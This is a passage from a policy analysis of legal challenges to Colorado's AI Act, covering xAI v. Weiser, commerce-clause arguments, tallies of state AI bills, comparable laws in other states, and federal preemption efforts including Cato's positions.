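Both arguments became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens, wherever the farm is. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so producers argued that California was effectively regulating farms elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled for California, and all nine justices refused to adopt a near-automatic rule against state laws with large effects outside the state.

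The justices disagreed about the *Pike* balancing test. Three of the five in the majority thought that judges have no way to weigh money against a moral interest such as the treatment of animals, and four of the five thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Six of the nine justices would have kept the test in some form. xAI could therefore still use it, but its claim that it would have to alter Grok nationwide closely resembles the pork producers' claim about their farms.

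xAI relies on a footnote in *Ross* that leaves room to challenge laws directly regulating out-of-state transactions "by those with no connection to the State". The description does not fit xAI very well. It has no offices in Colorado, but it says in the same complaint that it does business there and has many registered users in the state.

Its example of a travelling patient is more persuasive. The Act protected any "Colorado resident" without saying where the person had to be. If a Coloradan visited a clinic in another state and the clinic used Grok in a medical decision, the Act might have applied. In 2022, a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on precious metals dealers partly because it covered sales to Minnesotans anywhere in the world. A court could have fixed this defect by limiting the Act to decisions made in Colorado, which would have left most of it standing.

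xAI argues under the *Pike* test that the Act brought little benefit because federal statutes such as Title VII "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same areas. But in its First Amendment claim, xAI describes Title VII and similar laws as aimed at intentional discrimination, and faults Colorado for going further by covering unequal results. These positions are hard to reconcile. If the older laws already cover outcomes, the Act added less benefit, but it also departed less from those laws.

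The patchwork objection is hard for a court to use, because a judge normally weighs only the burden of the challenged law, and each of fifty differing laws might pass on its own. The best precedent for Huddleston's side in Colorado may be *ACLU v. Johnson* (1999), decided 24 years before *Ross*. In that case, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado ruled against a New Mexico law on online material harmful to minors. The judges thought the internet needed "a cohesive national scheme of regulation".

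Scholars have not settled the question either. *Artificial Authority* (2025), a law journal article, uses Colorado's Act as its case study of a state AI law that may burden interstate commerce. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Frazier cited work from 2021 and 2024 on the uncertain limits of a state's power beyond its borders. Congress could settle the matter by statute. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that a federal preference for fewer state rules is not enough to displace state law. The White House statements that xAI quotes at length therefore do not displace Colorado's law.

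### The case so far

xAI filed *xAI v. Weiser* in the federal district court in Denver on April 9, 2026. The defendant, Attorney General Phil Weiser, had himself called the Act "really problematic" the previous August. Besides the two speech claims and the two commerce claims, xAI alleged that the Act was too vague and that its diversity exemption denied people the equal protection of the laws. The complaint includes a quotation from a Cato blog post about the dangers of a patchwork, as an example of continuing criticism.

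The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24. The judge agreed the same day, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to enter equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. The approval was therefore not a judgment on the merits. The intervention was the Trump administration's first step in court to limit state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

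The Justice Department filed its own complaint on equal protection grounds. It argued that the Act would make companies "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics", as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports. In a passage reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department reasoned that AI outputs will always show some disparities between groups, and that companies that fear liability will adjust their systems until the disparities disappear.

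The pressure on employers is real, but they can respond to it in more than one way. If a hiring program passes fewer women because it rewards unbroken years of work, the employer can drop that factor for everyone. Adding points to women's scores would be illegal because in 1991 Congress banned adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, so it could also have been algorithmic discrimination under the Act. The department's theory would threaten far more than Colorado's law, because Title VII's disparate impact rule puts similar pressure on employers. Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that rule's conflict with equal protection in 2009, and the Supreme Court has yet to resolve it.

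Also on April 24, the parties jointly asked the court to suspend the case and halt enforcement, because the legislature might soon change the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on April 27, reasoning that a pause would save the parties money and harm nobody. He did not consider whether the Act was constitutional. xAI had not yet asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have required it to show that it was likely to win.

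The order also covers the replacement law, SB 26-189. It bars Weiser from investigating or penalising violations of the 2024 Act, or of any law replacing it from the same legislative session, that occur no later than fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. SB 26-189 came out of that session, and the order's wording does not limit the protection to xAI, so companies may get a binding grace period after January 1, 2027, of the kind Crenshaw requested.

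xAI must file its request, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules. If the Colorado Attorney General's Office meets its January 1 deadline, xAI must file by January 28 at the latest. The Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, last updated on November 16, 2026, lists no such request, no ruling on the merits and no brief from Cato or any other outside group.

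Colorado has dropped the duty of reasonable care, which was the main target of both xAI's first claim and Inserra's post. An amended complaint would therefore have to be quite different, and the court may never decide whether the duty violated the First Amendment.

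## Evidence from counts of state AI bills

Cato's writers mostly address their complaint about a patchwork of state laws to Congress, because judges can do little about it. Part of their evidence is the number of AI bills in state legislatures, though Cato does not appear to keep its own tally. In its Winter 2024–2025 issue, the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* reported that at least 40 states had introduced AI bills in 2024 and that six had enacted laws or adopted resolutions. The article took both figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures, whose count ran only to June 3. MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, gives a full-year total of 635 bills in 45 states, of which 99 became law, on its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*.

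The article also says that Colorado's legislature passed its Act in August 2024, but it did so in May. By June 24, Rinehart (2024) had already expressed regret in *The Lurking Dangers in State-Level AI Regulation* that Polis hadn't vetoed it.

The late-2025 Cato Institute post gives larger numbers, over 1,000 bills and more than 160 laws "to date", without citing a source. These look like figures for 2025 alone. MultiState counted 1,136 bills and 136 new laws that year, according to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Adding MultiState's 2024 figures gives roughly 1,770 bills and 235 laws, so the post's numbers would be too low for a running total. The post's author warns that the laws range from Colorado's to "more general studies" of AI's effects.

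### Why the tallies for 2025 differ

Hayden uses the MultiState data against the patchwork argument. Only 12 percent of the bills became law, and 81 percent of those laws put no mandate on private AI companies, leaving 26 that did. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, makes a similar case with a database from Vanderbilt University. It also cites a much shorter list from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) made a separate count for the Future of Privacy Forum in *The State of State AI*.

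| Who reports the count | Bills | Became law | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayden, from MultiState | 1,136 | 136 (12%) | Bills related to AI |
| Winters and Weiland, from Vanderbilt | 1,065 | 219 (21%) | Bills related to AI, up to August 11 |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | About 20 (about 9%) | Bills that could affect private companies' AI, up to October |
| Winters and Weiland, from the IAPP | 56 | 6 (11%) | General rules for private organisations only, up to July |

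The bill counts differ mainly because the trackers include different kinds of bills. Gluck and colleagues left out bills that mention AI in passing, update criminal codes or support worker training, since these are unlikely to impose requirements on AI companies. Their figure of about twenty laws seems to include eleven bills that governors had signed, along with nine still awaiting a decision.

The difference between the two broad counts, 136 laws and 219, is harder to explain. The Vanderbilt count has the higher total, even though it started from slightly fewer bills and stopped before California enacted a large batch of AI bills. It may include more laws that mention AI only briefly, such as state budgets, which nearly always pass. Hayden's own collection of 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 includes 43 budget laws, some of which fund things like AI to help control invasive species.

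Other estimates for 2025 fall between these figures or below them. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the total at roughly 100 laws in 38 states. A Stanford report counted 150, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). Goodwin also reports that by June 15, 2026, state legislatures had more than 1,500 AI bills under consideration that year, but does not say how many were enacted.

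### What a count can show about a patchwork

These totals don't measure how much the laws a company must follow differ from each other. A hundred laws creating study committees would cost a software firm nothing, while two laws with incompatible requirements could keep its product out of a state. The percentages don't help much either, because a firm has to obey the laws that pass, however many other bills fail. Winters and Weiland, for example, point out that AI bills make up only about 0.4 percent of the nearly 250,000 bills that state legislators introduce in a year.

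Hayden's figure of 26 is more informative because it counts only laws that regulate AI companies. That is not a trivial number for one year. Across all three years, 33 of the 276 laws had specific rules for developers or deployers, and those 33 came from 12 states.

Cato's best argument applies even if only one state passes a strict AI law. The late-2025 post warns that a company might withhold a product from the whole country to avoid breaking that law. The post adds that laws friendly to AI companies can also create more work for them. If every state ran its own sandbox, a program for testing products under relaxed rules, a company would have to apply to each one unless the states recognised each other's approvals.

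Huddleston uses data privacy, where more than 19 states had passed broad laws by 2025, as evidence of what differing state laws cost. She cites California's estimate that complying with its privacy law could initially cost $55 billion or more. That estimate covers a single law, not the added cost of differing ones, and companies would face similar costs if Congress imposed the same rules nationwide. She also cites a January 2022 projection by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation that the patchwork of state privacy laws will cost the economy over $1 trillion by 2032. This projection addresses the cost of differing laws more directly, but it was made before most of those laws existed.

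If the employer with 200 staff hired in Colorado, Connecticut and California, it would have to tell applicants in all three states about its ranking program. Colorado's new law would let a rejected applicant ask for human review, Connecticut's emphasises seeing and correcting personal data, and California's lets people opt out. Guy Brenner, an employment lawyer, told S&P Global (2026) that the real challenge for employers is working out which laws apply where. Ryan Thompson, another lawyer, expected considerable overlap, and thought that a company complying with Colorado's law might already be doing much of what Connecticut's employment rules require. The three laws don't contradict each other, so the employer could offer every applicant all of these rights. That would be simpler to run but would cost more than offering applicants only the rights their own state requires.

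### The bills closest to Colorado's

Few of the bills in these counts resemble the Colorado AI Act. Gluck and colleagues found about two dozen bills on high-risk systems in 2025. Only five advanced beyond one chamber, and no state enacted a new law as broad as Colorado's. The substantial rules that passed amended existing laws, such as Connecticut's privacy statute. Rachel Marmor, a lawyer, told S&P Global that many states avoided broad bills on algorithmic discrimination in 2026 because of federal pressure.

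Connecticut's legislature tried to regulate AI in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 2024 bill, SB 2, was the model for Colorado's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage* explains that, until the middle of 2026, SB 2 would have given companies sixty days to fix a violation. Colorado's Act had no such period. Governor Lamont argued against regulating AI state by state, according to Lazzaro's *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* (2024), and the bill failed under his veto threat. In 2025 the state Senate cut another SB 2 down mostly to transparency rules and passed it, but it did not become law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that the legislature passed SB 5 on May 1, 2026, and that Lamont intended to sign it. Most of its provisions were to take effect on October 1.

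SB 5 is narrower than Colorado's Act on automated decisions because it concentrates on employment. It is wider on other subjects, with rules for companion chatbots, labels for AI-generated media and protection for whistleblowers at leading AI developers. An employer in Connecticut cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its software, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The Cato post recommends this sort of clarification. A court may also treat an employer's own bias testing as a point in its favour, so employers have a reason to calculate a figure like the 0.70 ratio even though SB 5 does not require it.

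Virginia came closer to copying Colorado. HB 2094 passed by slim margins and largely mirrored the Act, including its impact assessments, risk management and review of adverse decisions, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025, calling it burdensome to industry. Consumer advocates had opposed it too. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) argues that the bill's many exemptions would have made it almost meaningless in practice. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that Virginians shared Cato's objections.

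Cato's writers do not appear to have commented on the Connecticut or Virginia bills. The R Street Institute did the free-market lobbying in both states. In *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, Thierer (2025) told Connecticut legislators that the bill would discourage competition and investment. Thierer and Melvin urged Governor Youngkin to veto Virginia's HB 2094.

Inserra says that Colorado's approach inspired the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which Texas enacted in 2025 after softening it considerably. The final law forbids using AI to intentionally discriminate against a protected class, and Hayden notes that disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. A program that passes women at 70 percent of the rate for men would not break this law on those numbers alone. When Polis signed Colorado's Act, he complained that it lacked an intent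 requirement.

Inserra counts the intent requirement in TRAIGA's favour but still calls the law's burdens "extensive and often vague". For this he links to an R Street commentary that urged Texas to reject the bill, so it was evidently written before the bill passed. He expects developers to restrict their models' outputs to please Texan officials. His more persuasive point is that a conservative state could pass a law like Colorado's that forbids different outputs. In the Vanderbilt data, states that Trump won in 2024 passed 62 percent of the AI laws of 2025.

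### Cato's remedy

Cato's writers want Congress to override state AI rules. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such rules as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Polis had backed the moratorium, as AEI notes, although he had signed one of the laws it was meant to stop. Huddleston supported it as a pause that would give Congress time to debate, and stressed that generally applicable laws would have remained in force.

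The late-2025 post's proposal would also let states keep control of how their agencies use AI and the data they collect. States could still reform energy policy, which affects AI companies indirectly.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump tried to get around Congress by signing an executive order on state AI laws. The order directed the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other agencies to act against those laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). A Cato Institute post called the order "a positive step" but expressed doubts about its instructions to the FTC.

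The earlier post, written when the order was only a draft, favored a statute because a later president can revoke an executive order quickly and because an order leaves state laws standing unless courts rule against them. It added that Congress could draw a more careful line between state and federal powers. It cited as precedents the Internet Tax Freedom Act and Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, answers in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that the tax law was narrow.

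A moratorium without a federal rule to replace the state laws may also have a legal problem. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that when Congress has overridden state laws, it has usually put a federal rule in their place.

But Cato's writers distrust the agencies likely to run a federal scheme. The late-2025 post warns against a law that would give agencies "greater unchecked authority" over AI. Huddleston would let an agency regulate AI only within its existing field, under clear instructions from Congress. For example, the Department of Transportation could write rules for self-driving cars, but could not claim authority over chatbots just because they provide traffic information.

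Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then drafted a federal law that Cato's writers did not want. Kevin Frazier and Huddleston criticised her 291-page TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in a Cato Institute post in March 2026. They objected to five parts of it:

- a vague duty of care for AI developers;
- rules meant to protect children that could suppress lawful speech;
- copyright limits on training data;
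- compulsory outside audits for discrimination based on political affiliation;
- lawsuits against developers by private parties as well as attorneys general.

The duty of care and the search for bias resemble parts of Colorado's Act. The private lawsuits go further, since Colorado had left enforcement to its attorney general, as Frazier and Huddleston prefer. Huddleston opposes a strict national rule as well as rules that differ from state to state. Hayden praised the same draft for leaving states free to pass stronger protections for children and consumers. Huddleston wants federal law to be "a ceiling not a floor", at least for data privacy, because otherwise small firms would still face a patchwork of state rules.

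The White House published its own framework that month, asking Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to spare those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. Colorado's hiring rules could be overridden or spared under this framework, since they burden companies in order to protect consumers. Another Cato Institute post welcomed the framework as a light-touch approach.

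### Leaving it to the states

The *Regulation* article took a more patient view of the states, ending with the hope that "the laboratories of the states" would help separate good policy from costly or unnecessary intervention. It also suggested that a working group of legislators from several states draft a model bill. If enough states adopted it, their laws would be more alike, even without action by Congress.

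In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) go further, arguing that states are the only effective check on AI companies while Congress does almost nothing. They think the complaint about a patchwork "rings hollow" because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs manage with local rules, and large AI companies already comply with stricter European ones. Cars and drugs are poor examples, since their main safety standards are federal. The fact that the largest AI companies can afford to comply also doesn't address Huddleston's concern about small ones.

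Colorado's experience gives some support to the hope that states can serve as policy laboratories. Its legislators passed a law, heard the objections and replaced it, while other states mostly declined to copy it. But the Act never took effect, so legislators learned how much people disliked it but not whether it would reduce discrimination.

### Where preemption stands

In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, considers the release important regardless of the draft's details because it showed that Congress recognised AI policy as its responsibility. Goodwin reports that the draft would override certain state laws on AI development for three years but leave much of the patchwork in place. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*,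 calls the preemption sweeping and thinks the draft would do more harm than good as written.

Both descriptions could be right. Bullock is concerned with the safety of the most advanced models, and state laws on that subject mainly regulate developers. Colorado requires notices and human review from the companies that use AI to make decisions, and those requirements would probably survive a ban on state rules for AI development. In his November 13 post, Londoño still treated a federal law as work for the next Congress.

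The December order required the FTC to explain how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies when a developer alters a model's outputs because of a state law. The FTC proposed a policy statement on July 1, 2026 and took comments until the end of the month, according to Inside Privacy (2026). In the proposal, the agency cites the original Colorado Act as an example of states making companies "embed ideological bias" in their models. It adds that SB 26-189 "poses many of the same concerns" and that federal law may preempt it because the new law's liability provisions pressure developers to change outputs, as Arnold & Porter reports.

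Those provisions mostly apply Colorado's existing discrimination law to automated decisions. If they put unlawful pressure on developers, any discrimination law that can apply to a software company might do the same. Cato's writers rely on such laws to deal with the misuse of AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the statement, arguing that it claims powers Congress never granted.

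Cato's *Public Comment re* (Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño 2026) credited the FTC with drawing attention to the free speech problems in state laws, but questioned whether federal regulators should decide what makes a model accurate. The late-2025 post had raised the same objection to the draft order. A policy statement cannot repeal a state law, and Arnold & Porter advises companies to expect SB 26-189 to take effect on schedule.
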